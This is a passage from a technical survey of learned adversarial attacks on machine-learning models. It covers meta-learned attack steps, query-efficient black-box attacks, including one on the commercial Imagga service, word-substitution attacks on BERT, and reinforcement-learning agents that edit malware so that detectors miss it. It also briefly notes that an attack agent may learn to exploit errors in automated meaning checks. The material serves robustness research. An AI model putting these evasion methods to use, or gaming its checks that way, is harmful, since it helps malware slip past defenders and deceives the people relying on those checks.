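An attacker can train a program to search for adversarial examples step by step. At each step, the program computes a gradient or queries the target, then uses what it learned from earlier attacks to decide what to do with the result. A trained generator, by contrast, outputs a perturbation without checking how the target responds to that input.

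Learning the steps of an attack from earlier attacks is a form of meta-learning, or "learning to learn", in which a program trains on many separate problems so that it needs less data or computation for the next one. Each problem is an attack on one input and one model. Training has two nested loops. The inner loop runs an attack, and the outer loop adjusts the attack's parameters so that it would have done better.

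Such a program could learn from a family of circular boundaries, where the score is a² + b² − r² and the input is at (2, 0). On the circle of radius 1, DeepFool's first step moved the input 0.75 toward a boundary that was 1 away. An attacker who has seen many such circles might learn to lengthen that step by a third. A generator trained on the same circles would learn to move this input by 1.

| New boundary | Distance to it | DeepFool's first step | Learned step | Generator |
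|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of radius 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Circle of radius 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 1.12 | 1 |
| Straight line a = 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

The learned step adapts to each boundary because it uses the new score and slope. It crosses the larger circle in one step, where DeepFool needs two, and gets closer to the smaller circle than DeepFool. But the learned rule relies on boundaries curving as they did in training, so it goes a third too far on the straight line, where DeepFool is exact. The generator moves the input further than necessary for the larger circle and fails on the other two boundaries.

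### A recurrent network in place of the gradient's sign

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, kept the loop of projected gradient descent (PGD) and changed only how it turns a gradient into a move. PGD takes the gradient's sign. Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack (MAMA) passes the gradient to a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next:

move, new memory = network(gradient, old memory)

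new image = old image + α × move, clipped to the budget.

A tanh at the end of the network keeps every move between −1 and 1, so no pixel value changes by more than α in one step. The same network, with two layers of 20 units, processes each value separately, using only that value's gradients. It therefore has only about 5,000 weights and works on images of any size, but it can't learn patterns that span neighbouring pixels. But it can learn to respond to a sequence of gradients. For example, if a value's gradient keeps changing sign, PGD moves the value back and forth by the full step, while the network can make smaller moves.

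To train the network, Yang and colleagues ran 20-step attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, summed the loss after every step, and adjusted the network's weights to raise the total. Clipping would block part of the training signal, so they computed the training gradients without it. They also subtracted a penalty of 0.1 times the squared difference between the move and the gradient's sign, which keeps the learned rule close to PGD unless a different move raises the loss enough to outweigh the penalty. Without this penalty, training took longer and the attack was weaker.

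#### Defences the network has not seen

A network trained on one defence may learn habits that do not suit another. MAMA's training imitates this change of target. It uses four defences and sets one aside in each round. If J is the training objective and φ the network's weights, the method maximises

J(φ; three defences) + J(φ′; fourth defence), where φ′ = φ + β × gradient of J(φ; three defences).

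The second term rewards weights for which a training step on three defences also improves the attack on the fourth. The table gives robust accuracy after 20 steps for two defended models, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Rule for the steps | "Pre-Training" model | "FastAT" model |
|---|---|---|
| PGD's sign rule | 56.77% | 46.69% |
| Network trained on this model | 56.63% | 46.54% |
| Best network trained on a single other defence | 56.84% | 46.78% |
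| Network trained on four other defences together | 56.81% | 46.75% |
| MAMA, trained on the same four | 56.74% | 46.69% |

On the defence it was trained on, the network beats PGD by about 0.15 percentage points, or 15 of the 10,000 test images. Without MAMA's extra term, a network trained on other defences does slightly worse than PGD, which involves no learning. Adding the term brings it roughly level with PGD. These differences are tiny but probably not noise, since repeated training runs of the single-defence version varied by only about 0.01 points.

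Yang and colleagues trained the single-defence networks on images from the test set. This overlap seems to matter little, because training on 1,000 of the images worked about as well as training on all 10,000.

A larger test used MAMA with 100 steps and 20 restarts on 12 defences, eight of them new to the network. It combined MAMA with output diversified initialisation (ODI), a hand-written method that begins each restart by pushing the model's logits in a random direction.

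| Attack | Forward passes per image | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with the margin loss | 2,000 | 54.76% |
| PGD with ODI | 2,000 | 53.43% |
| AutoAttack | 7,400 | 53.41% |
| MAMA with ODI | 2,000 | 53.31% |

MAMA gave the lowest robust accuracy on all 12 defences, and it needed far fewer passes than AutoAttack. But most of the improvement over PGD came from ODI, which lowered average robust accuracy by 1.33 points, while the learned steps lowered it by a further 0.12. This further drop was the same on the eight new defences as on the four used in training. MAMA's largest lead over AutoAttack was 0.40 points, on a model where ODI with ordinary steps was already 0.28 points ahead.

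The network also ran on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models without retraining, where it matched AutoAttack or beat it by up to 0.05 points. The sign rule, with enough steps and restarts, may leave few errors for a better rule to find.

#### An attacker that trains alongside the classifier

*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a learned attack for adversarial training. A convolutional network replaces the usual search for perturbations, which can push the classifier's weights in the wrong direction when it is done poorly. The network outputs the whole perturbation and keeps it within the budget with a tanh multiplied by ε.

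Jiang and colleagues describe three versions. The "naive" attacker receives only the image, so it is a generator like those in the previous section. The gradient attacker also receives the gradient of the classifier's loss. The multi-step attacker runs the same network twice, and the second run uses the altered image and a new gradient. They stop at two steps because training through more steps takes too much computation.

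The attacker learns to raise the classifier's loss while the classifier learns to lower it. Each update changes the classifier slightly, which creates a new attack problem and gives the attacker the variety that meta-learning needs. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues report that this method gives higher robust accuracy than training with PGD and takes less computation. The reduction in computation is plausible because the attacker uses at most two gradients per image, while PGD uses one for every step.

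Such an attacker specialises in the classifier it was trained against. Its training includes nothing like MAMA's fourth defence, so we have less reason to expect it to work on an unrelated model.

### Tuning a minimum-norm attack

MAMA and the attackers from Jiang and colleagues work within a fixed budget, whereas the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) looks for the smallest change that fools the model. Mura and colleagues applied learning to FMN. Their version, HO-FMN, keeps hand-written update rules and uses trial runs on the target model to choose among them.

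The choices are three losses (the margin loss, cross-entropy and the ratio loss from AutoAttack) and three optimisers (plain gradient descent, Adam and AdaMax, a variant of Adam). Gradient descent can use either of two step-size schedules, so there are 12 combinations. Each combination has numerical settings, such as the step length and the momentum, and HO-FMN tries 32 sets of them on batches of 128 images. It spreads the first eight sets across the permitted range. After that, a regression model predicts the median perturbation for untested settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. HO-FMN uses these estimates to pick settings whose predicted median is small or very uncertain, and it keeps the settings that give the smallest median.

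Mura and colleagues tested the tuned L-infinity attacks on 12 robust models, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, using 1,000 new images per dataset. They compared robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The combination that ranked first in tuning reduced robust accuracy more than the original FMN did on every model, by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points and by 2.6 on average.

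That is a much larger gain than MAMA's, but HO-FMN started from a weaker attack. The results were closer against APGD, the PGD variant that sets its own step sizes. Mura and colleagues report that HO-FMN did better on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, but that count uses the best of three tuned combinations, chosen on the test images themselves. The top-ranked combination alone beat the better of two APGD versions on four models, tied on one and lost on four. On ImageNet it won on all three models, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Mura and colleagues left out the other attacks in AutoAttack because they thought it unfair to compare four attacks with one.

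The most successful combination on CIFAR-10, which ranked first on six of the nine models, was close to the original FMN. It used plain gradient descent and the original schedule but replaced the margin loss with the ratio loss. A user might therefore get much of the benefit by changing the loss and skipping most of the search.

The search has to start again for each model. Tuning one combination took about 263 seconds on one graphics card, so tuning all 12 takes about 53 minutes. In a timing test on one model, the tuned attack took about 5 seconds for a batch of 128 images and found a median perturbation of 0.053. APGD, with a binary search over budgets, took about 15 seconds to reach 0.054. The tuned attack therefore saves about 10 seconds per batch, which makes up the time spent tuning one combination after roughly 3,300 images. Making up the time for all 12 takes about 39,000 images,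 more than the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set.

### Learning to use fewer queries

An attacker who sees only a model's outputs has more to gain from learning from earlier attacks. She can practice on her own models, which she can query as often as she likes, and use what she learns to attack the target with fewer queries.

Du and colleagues did this in 2020 with their query-efficient meta attack. As Yin and colleagues describe it, a network learns to produce gradients, and the attack on a new target uses the network's output as the direction of each update. NES estimates every gradient from scratch, which the meta attack is meant to avoid. Yin and colleagues ran both attacks with a limit of 10,000 queries per image, and their averages count only successful attacks.

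| Target | NES: success | NES: average queries | Meta attack: success | Meta attack: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet, any wrong label | 99.4% | 431 | 99.8% | 759 |
| Inception-v3, any wrong label | 95.8% | 1,112 | 94.7% | 2,635 |
| Inception-v3, chosen label | 63.3% | 4,921 | 19.5% | 7,177 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, any wrong label | 23.5% | 7,502 | 53.8% | 4,832 |

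The learned attack was clearly better on the adversarially trained model, but worse or slower on the others. These figures come from researchers with a competing method, who may not have found the learned attack's best settings. Still, the results suggest that learning alone does not guarantee an advantage over a simple hand-written estimate.

#### Learned sizes and colours for Square Attack

Square Attack shrinks its random squares at fixed query counts, however the attack is going. Yatsura and colleagues trained a small network to choose the size instead. It receives the share of the query budget already used and a running measure of success, R:

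new R = γ × old R + (1 − γ) × 4 × s,

where s is 1 if the last square helped and 0 if it did not, and γ sets how slowly the measure forgets. R settles near 1 if a quarter of recent squares helped and near 0.2 if one in twenty did. A second network receives similar information for each of the eight possible colours and decides how often to use them. Both have two hidden layers of ten neurons.

Yatsura and colleagues trained the networks to attack a single ResNet-18, which they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Backpropagating the final loss through hundreds of random squares would give a very noisy training signal, so the networks learned to raise the loss as much as possible with the next square alone. This objective is short-sighted, but it worked. Training uses the ResNet-18's gradients, while the finished attack needs only the target model's scores.

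The size network learned to shrink the squares more slowly when many of them improve the attack, which a fixed schedule cannot do. Against one defended model, the colour network chose black and white about 18 per cent of the time each, compared with 12.5 per cent if colours were chosen uniformly.

Yatsura and colleagues tested the attack on 16 defended CIFAR-10 models and compared it with the better of two hand-set schedules.

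| Queries per image | Average reduction in robust accuracy beyond the hand-set schedules |
|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 points |
| 1,000 | 3.87 points |
| 2,500 | 1.63 points |
| 5,000 | 0.38 points |

On the two models with full results in the main comparison, 500 queries with the networks lowered robust accuracy about as much as 1,000 with a hand-set schedule. The advantage shrinks with more queries, because the ordinary search can then make up for poorly chosen sizes. The learned attack is still weaker than white-box attacks. After 5,000 queries, one of the two models still had a robust accuracy of 49.8 per cent, compared with its published figure of 43.2 per cent.

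The networks' inputs contain no information about image content, so the networks can run on other datasets unchanged. The measured gain depends on the baseline. On each of two adversarially trained ImageNet models, the learned attack with 500 queries lowered robust accuracy by 7.3 points more than the original Square Attack schedule, but only about 2 points more than the schedule in AutoAttack.

On undefended ImageNet models, the learned attack improved most on the original schedule when it had to produce a specific wrong label. With 2,500 queries, it succeeded on 64 per cent of the images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, compared with 19 per cent for the original schedule. On Inception-v3, when any wrong label was allowed, the learned attack did slightly worse than the original schedule at 2,500 and 5,000 queries.

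Training took ten passes over 1,000 images with 1,000 squares each, or 10 million squares, and each square also needed a backward pass. If the trained attack saves 500 queries per image, the attacker has to attack at least 20,000 images before she saves computation overall. She may not mind, since training runs entirely on her own model and needs no queries to the target.

#### A generator that adapts to each image

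Yin and colleagues combined a generator with a query attack. Their generator takes an image and a list of random numbers and outputs a perturbation, so it can produce many perturbations for one image. It first learns to imitate perturbations that PGD finds on a substitute model.

The meta-learning stage uses a method called Reptile. For each of 16 images, the program copies the generator and trains the copy for four steps on that image alone. It then moves the original generator's weights part of the way towards the average of the 16 copies. With just two copies, if training changes a weight from 1.0 to 1.2 in one and 1.4 in the other, their average is 1.3, and Reptile might move the original weight to 1.1. Repeating this produces weights that a few training steps can adapt to a new image.

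The program learns from earlier attacks on the same target as well as from its training. When attacking the target, it adjusts the last three layers of the substitute to match the target's outputs for earlier images and their altered versions. It then uses this substitute to adapt the generator to the new image, which requires no queries to the target. The first query tests the resulting perturbation. If it fails, an ordinary query attack such as Square Attack starts from that perturbation, and the program uses the target's outputs to update the substitute.

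The table gives the average number of queries for Square Attack alone and with the generator. Each figure is an average over four models, except for adversarially trained models, where it is an average over two.

| Targets | Square alone | With the generator | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 249 | 44 | 82% |
| CIFAR-100, with a generator trained on CIFAR-10 | 154 | 75 | 51% |
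| ImageNet, any wrong label | 126 | 60 | 52% |
| ImageNet, chosen label | 1,420 | 1,047 | 26% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained, any wrong label | 906 | 795 | 12% |

Success rates hardly changed, because Square Attack already succeeded on at least 99 per cent of images for every undefended model. On the adversarially trained models, the rates stayed at 91 to 92 per cent.

The saving falls as the targets become less like the substitute. Yin and colleagues point out that adversarial training moves a model's decision boundaries away from those of an ordinary model, so perturbations from an ordinary substitute transfer less well. On one adversarially trained model, adding the generator to SignHunter, another query attack, lowered its success rate from 88.2 to 86.5 per cent and raised its average number of queries. The ImageNet results may also overstate how well the method works, because the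 generator was trained on the same ten classes as the test images.

The generator helps most against defences that interfere with the queries. When a defender compressed every image before classifying it, NES succeeded on only 13.2 per cent of images, probably because the compression removed many of the small trial changes NES makes. NES succeeded on 98.9 per cent when it started from the generator's perturbation.

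#### How much comes from the substitute

Square Attack uses no substitute model, so the comparison above mixes the benefit of meta-learning with the benefit of having a substitute. Another test by Yin and colleagues helps separate the two. They ran four ordinary transfer attacks on a ResNet-50 substitute, trained a version of the generator on each attack's perturbations, and tested the results on four ImageNet models without querying them for feedback.

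| Transfer attack | Average success alone | Average success of the generator trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 29.4% | 51.2% |
| Momentum | 52.8% | 62.9% |
| Momentum with smoothed gradients | 56.2% | 58.7% |
| Random resizing | 37.4% | 67.2% |

The best generator beat the best ordinary attack by 11 points, so meta-learning does add something. But the tests with queries used a different generator, one trained on PGD's perturbations. Before it learns anything from the target, this generator is about as successful as an ordinary momentum attack.

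An attacker could have saved many of the same queries by starting Square Attack from a momentum perturbation instead of using the generator. With the generator, more than half of the successful attacks on three of the four ImageNet models needed only one query. The momentum attack alone fooled these three models on 56 to 67 per cent of images, so more than half of the successful attacks starting from it would also have needed only one query.

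#### The test on Imagga

Yin and colleagues also attacked Imagga, a commercial service that returns labels and scores for photographs. They took 100 photographs from ImageNet and allowed 500 queries for each. An attack succeeded if it removed the three labels that had originally scored highest.

| Query attack | Success alone | Average queries alone | Success with the generator | Average queries with the generator |
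|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 44% | 35 | 67% | 9 |
| CG-Attack | 74% | 34 | 81% | 21 |
| SimBA | 45% | 94 | 57% | 46 |
| SignHunter | 51% | 45 | 82% | 20 |
| Square | 49% | 51 | 69% | 14 |
| Du and colleagues' meta attack | 16% | 230 | 61% | 101 |

The generator raised the success rate of all six attacks by 7 to 45 percentage points, even though the attackers did not know what data Imagga's model was trained on. For each attack, at least half of the successes came on the first query, so with Square Attack at least 35 of the 100 photographs needed no search on the service.

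Removing three labels is easier than making the service give a wrong answer. A picture of a dog that loses the labels "dog", "pet" and "puppy" might still get "animal", which is correct. The photographs also came from the collection the substitute was trained on, so an attacker with other kinds of images would probably save fewer queries.

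## Reinforcement learning and edits to text and software

Most of the attacks described so far change pixel values or measurements, which can change by any small amount. Text and program files can only be changed in discrete steps, such as replacing a word or adding a piece of code. The altered text must also keep its meaning, and the program must still do what it did before.

### Why a gradient is not enough

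A text classifier turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers, so it has gradients. Suppose the gradient shows that lowering the first number for "charming" by 0.1 would make a film review look less positive to the classifier. Almost certainly, no word has exactly those numbers. The attacker has to substitute another word, but the gradient only describes the effect of small changes to the current word's numbers.

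*HotFlip* (2017) uses the gradient to estimate the effect of each possible jump. It represents a word as a list with a 1 in that word's position and a 0 in every other position. Swapping word A for word B changes A's entry from 1 to 0 and B's from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

slope for B − slope for A.

One backward pass gives this estimate for every swap. But the estimate is exact only for a linear model, and a single swap often moves the embedding a long way. The gradient also contains no information about whether B means the same as A. When *HotFlip* allowed only swaps likely to preserve the meaning, one-word attacks rarely succeeded.

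A malware detector usually reads a program as a list of features, such as whether an app asks for a certain permission. The gradient may show which feature to change, but there may be no working program with the new list. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) calls this the inverse mapping problem. Adding a feature means adding real code, and removing one may remove something the program needs. Some detectors also use decision trees, which have no useful gradient.

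### What counts as a small edit

In this example, the review is "a charming film with a clever script", and the classifier calls a review positive if its score is at least 0.5. The scores below are made up.

| Swap | Words changed | Positive score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.92 |
| "movie" for "film" | 1 | 0.90 |
| "smart" for "clever" | 1 | 0.75 |
| "pleasant" for "charming" | 1 | 0.70 |
| "pleasant" for "charming" and "smart" for "clever" | 2 | 0.44 |
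| "passable" for "charming" | 1 | 0.38 |

The edits in the last two rows both make the classifier answer "negative". The "passable" edit is smaller by number of words changed, the equivalent of L0, but it turns praise into a lukewarm verdict, so the changed answer may be correct. The edit with two swaps stays closer to the original meaning.

Ranking edits by the number of characters changed gives yet another order. A misspelling may change one letter and leave the meaning intact, because readers still recognise the word. *HotFlip* reports that readers' median accuracy was 87.5 per cent on unaltered texts and 85.7 per cent on texts with character changes that had fooled a classifier.

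To measure how well an edit preserves meaning, researchers usually run the original and edited sentences through a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and take the cosine between the two lists. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, found that this similarity fell almost in a straight line as the share of changed words rose (R² of 0.94 for text classification). But they compared averages for whole datasets, so similarity and the share of changed words can disagree about a single sentence.

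Researchers usually measure a change to a program by counting edits, although one edit may change a few bytes and another most of the file. The size of the change matters less than it does for an image, since the user of an altered program has no original to compare it with.

Finding the true minimum takes a lot of computation even with a simple measure. If each word in a 20-word sentence has 50 possible replacements, there are 1,000 ways to change one word, 475,000 ways to change two and about 142 million ways to change three.

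### The attack as a series of decisions

An attack can use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each situation.

- The state is the current version of the text or program, sometimes with the target's latest answer.
- The actions are the permitted edits and, in some attacks, sending the current version to the target.
- The reward is positive when the target gives the wrong answer, and each edit or failed query may carry a cost.

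The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent runs many attacks and adjusts the policy so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process, because the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action.

McFadden and colleagues' agent loses 1 point for each edit and 1 for each failed query, and gains a large reward for success. With a reward of 10, an agent that makes both swaps in the review and then queries once scores 10 − 2 = 8. An agent that queries after the first swap scores 9 if the query succeeds, and 7 if it fails and the agent has to make the second swap and query again. If the early query succeeds with probability p, the average score is 7 + 2p, so querying early is better when p is above one half.

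A search with no experience might query the original, test each of the three synonyms separately, keep "pleasant", and then test each of the other two in combination with it, which takes six queries. An agent that has attacked thousands of reviews might need only one query because it has learned that words of praise matter more than "film".

But "passable" would earn the agent 9 points, more than the two milder swaps. The reward has to reflect whether an edit preserves the meaning, or the list of permitted edits has to exclude such words. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) takes the first approach. It trains a language model to paraphrase whole texts, with a reward that favours paraphrases meeting the conditions for a valid adversarial example. But automatic checks of meaning make errors, and an agent rewarded for passing them may learn to exploit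 those errors.

### Word substitutions and their human checks

TextFooler, the best-known word-substitution attack, follows a fixed search procedure and does no learning. Jin and colleagues' program ranks words by importance, measured by how much the classifier's score changes when each word is deleted. Starting with the most important word, it looks up as many as 50 synonyms and drops those that are a different part of speech or change the sentence encoder's output too much. If any remaining synonym changes the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that lowers the score most and goes on to the next word.

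Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, a widely used language model, after training it on several classification tasks. Each test used 1,000 texts.

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, single sentences | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
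| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |

They also showed two judges 100 altered movie-review sentences made to fool a different network. The judges' labels for the original and altered sentences agreed 92 per cent of the time, and the sentences scored 0.91 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected that people may call two sentences similar just because few words differ. They instead asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Changes made by the TextFooler attack averaged 3.28, below the 4 that means "agree". In one review, the attack replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "ride" with "motorbike", so a classifier that then labeled the review negative would hardly be mistaken. For half of TextFooler's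 examples, a grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but required much closer synonyms and sentences, and rejected any swap that introduced a grammatical error.

| Texts | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, stricter rules | Success, original rules | Success, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
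| Movie reviews, single sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |

Most of TextFooler's success therefore depended on loose rules about meaning. The stricter rules probably also exclude some good substitutions, so these low rates do not prove that the classifiers resist every attack that keeps the meaning.

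Later studies also found that word swaps often damage the meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), people rated preservation of meaning at 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 4. Such ratings are noisy, however. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that workers gave identical copies of IMDB reviews an average similarity of only 4.13 out of 5. A rating somewhat below the maximum is therefore weak evidence that the meaning changed, at least for long texts.

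In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), people chose substitutes closer in meaning to the original words than every automated attack tested did, except a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates its best attempts. Yet Morris and colleagues' judges gave a genetic attack only 2.70 out of 5, less than TextFooler, so replacing words with close equivalents apparently does not guarantee that the sentence keeps its meaning.

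Morris and colleagues also compared the genetic search with TextFooler's search under TextFooler's original rules. The genetic search succeeded on 95.0 per cent of movie reviews and changed 17.2 per cent of the words, while TextFooler's search succeeded on 91.1 per cent and changed 18.9 per cent. TextFooler's edits were therefore not the smallest available, but its search needed only 77 queries per text, compared with about 3,200 for the genetic search.

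#### Learned text attacks

Researchers use reinforcement learning for text mainly to reduce the number of queries. Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, used it to attack classifiers of film reviews and news. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, trained an agent on the history of its own attacks and reported that it was more successful and more efficient than recent hand-written methods.

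But better hand-written searches can save queries too. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) cut the number of queries by 75 per cent on average without reinforcement learning. It compared attacks over the same sets of permitted substitutions, so looser rules do not explain the saving.

### Malware detectors

A fair test of a learned attack on software compares it with random choices from the same edits. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues made this comparison in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*. Their target, a set of decision trees trained on 100,000 Windows programs, returned only "malicious" or "benign". The agent received a summary of each file in 2,350 numbers and could make up to ten edits, all meant to leave the program working. It earned 10 points for evading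 the detector and nothing otherwise, so the limit of ten edits took the place of a penalty for each edit.

The agent practised with 50,000 edits for each collection of malware. Anderson and colleagues then tested it on 200 new files from each, leaving out any that the detector already missed.

| Malware collection | Evasion by the agent | Evasion by random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 24% | 23% |
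| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut, a family of viruses | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox, a family of adware | 19% | 18% |

With at most 200 files per row, chance could easily produce differences of this size. The agent did tend to need slightly fewer edits when it succeeded. Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the altered files and found that two no longer worked properly, so the evasion rates overstate how often the attack produced usable malware.

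They also retrained the detector on altered ransomware, and the agent's success rate on new ransomware then fell from 12 to 8 per cent. The editing software had left recognisable traces in the files, and Anderson and colleagues warn that a retrained detector may learn to detect those traces instead of malware.

#### REPLICANT

McFadden and colleagues' study of Android malware gives much stronger evidence that learning helps. Their agent, REPLICANT, trains against a substitute detector and then attacks a target that returns only labels, with at most 20 queries per app. One part of its policy decides whether to edit or query, and another chooses the edit. Edits can only add to the app, which is meant to preserve its behaviour.

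The researchers gave all attacks the same edits and access. They tested 1,764 combinations of substitute and target detectors, which could differ in type, features and training period.

| Attack | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| APG, greedy choice of edits | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero, tree search | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| Random edits and queries | 59.4% | 10.4 |
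| EvadeDroid, random edits kept if they help | 56.6% | 11.7 |

Choosing edits at random succeeded more than half the time, so much of the attack's success comes from the edits themselves. Learning raised the success rate by 19.4 percentage points. In Anderson and colleagues' study it added at most 3, perhaps because their agent chose among a few dozen broad kinds of edit and the details were filled in at random, while REPLICANT chose among at least 1,700 specific edits.

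The design of the agent matters too. McFadden and colleagues adapted five earlier reinforcement-learning attacks to the same task, and REPLICANT beat them by 5.6 to 22.2 points. The weakest of the five therefore did slightly worse than choosing at random.

Running REPLICANT's trained policy on a new target succeeded 82 per cent more often, in relative terms, than reusing apps that had already fooled the substitute. These tests used the known effect of each edit on an app's features, so the results depend on the edits working as expected in real apps.

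Retraining a detector for 15 rounds on samples altered by a white-box version of REPLICANT kept the success rates of both that attack and a white-box version of APG below 17 per cent. A detector retrained on APG's samples was over five times more vulnerable to REPLICANT. The protection weakened when the attacker could make edits that the defender had not used in training.

### Image classifiers

Agents can also attack images, usually to save queries. In *Adversarial Agents*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) trained agents that see the image, its correct label and the classifier's scores. At each step, the agent uses one query to choose five pixel values and change each by at most 0.05. In the fixed-budget version, the reward is the fall in the correct class's log probability. This version undoes any change that does not lower that probability, so even an untrained agent performs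 a working random search. Training raised the agent's success rate by up to 13.2 per cent.

A second version also rewards small perturbations. At each step its reward is

fall in log-probability + c × fall in L2 distance from the original.

The sum of these rewards over an attack is the total fall in log-probability minus c times the final distance, because the intermediate distances cancel. This is close to the penalty that L-BFGS minimises, except that c is the same for all images.

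Domico and colleagues trained the agents on half the test images from CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number images, and attacked the other half. The table averages their results over three classifiers on each dataset. The query counts and sizes cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | Success | Queries | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with fixed budget | 48% | 298 | 0.30 |
| Agent rewarded for small changes | 45% | 172 | 0.29 |
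| Square Attack | 45% | 305 | 0.30 |
| Bandits | 33% | 583 | 0.30 |
| HopSkipJump | 27% | 748 | 0.30 |

At the same budget, the agent was only slightly better than Square Attack, which beat it in two of the six cases. The paper's largest claimed advantage, 17 points more success with 31 per cent fewer queries, comes from the agent without a fixed budget. That agent's perturbations averaged 0.42, compared with 0.30 for Square Attack, so the comparison was not equal. The query counts also leave out training, which used the target.

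The agent rewarded for small changes did not control their size well: the average ranged from 0.12 to 0.42 across the six cases. On one CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on 62 per cent of images with an average size of 0.35. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack succeeded on every image with an average of 0.17, though on a different CIFAR-10 network, so the agent's changes are probably much larger than necessary. In *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025) address size more directly by letting the agent both add and remove distortion at each step.

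Reinforcement learning can also help attack a single image without experience of earlier ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) train a new agent for each image and discard it afterwards. A small network, the critic, learns from past queries to predict the reward for any perturbation. The agent then trains on the critic's predictions, with 120 updates for each query to the target.

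On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a perturbation budget of 8/255, this attack and Square Attack both succeeded on every image that the classifier had labelled correctly. This attack needed a median of 50 queries, compared with 67 for Square Attack. It uses fewer queries because it does extra computation on the attacker's own machine, and each new image takes as much work as the first.

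## Programs that design and choose attacks

The agents in the previous section learned which edits to make, but people designed the rest of the attack, including the list of permitted edits and the reward. A program can take over some of that design work. It generates candidate attacks, runs each one on a test model, scores the results and uses the scores to decide what to try next. The set of candidates it can generate is its search space. HO-FMN had a small search space because it chose only the loss, optimiser and settings for one attack. Larger search spaces contain sequences of attacks, changes to the defended model or whole programs.

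### Sequences of known attacks

AutoAttack starts each of its four attacks from the original image and keeps any adversarial example it finds. In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) instead start each attack from the previous attack's output. The first attack can bring the image close to the decision boundary, which gives the next a better starting point. The combined changes could exceed the perturbation budget, so the program clips or rescales the total perturbation between attacks.

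Mao and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for the best short sequence of attacks, with a budget and a number of steps for each attack. For L-infinity, they supplied six attacks and the option of doing nothing, with eight budgets and eight step counts. This gives 7 × 8 × 8 = 448 choices for each position and about 90 million sequences of three. Each sequence's score is its success minus a penalty for every gradient it computes.

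Most attack sequences are poor. Even the best of 100 random ones was slightly weaker than ordinary PGD, leaving an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 52.09 per cent, compared with 51.95 per cent for PGD. The genetic algorithm lowered robust accuracy to 49.18 per cent after three days of computation on one graphics card. Its best sequence ran an attack that tries several wrong labels, ran it again with fewer steps, and finished with an L-infinity version of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

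Mao and colleagues then used the same sequence on six other defences. The table averages all seven, with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1,000 | 41.7% |
| Best single attack in the pool | 900 | 38.6% |
| Best ensemble, each attack starting afresh | 800 | 38.1% |
| AutoAttack | 4,850 | 37.8% |
| Best sequence | 800 | 37.6% |

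The sequence is only slightly stronger than AutoAttack but needs about a sixth of the gradients. Running a new search for each defence lowered the average by only another 0.1 points. The gains were larger on two ImageNet models, at 1.7 and 2.1 points under L-infinity.

### Adaptive attacks

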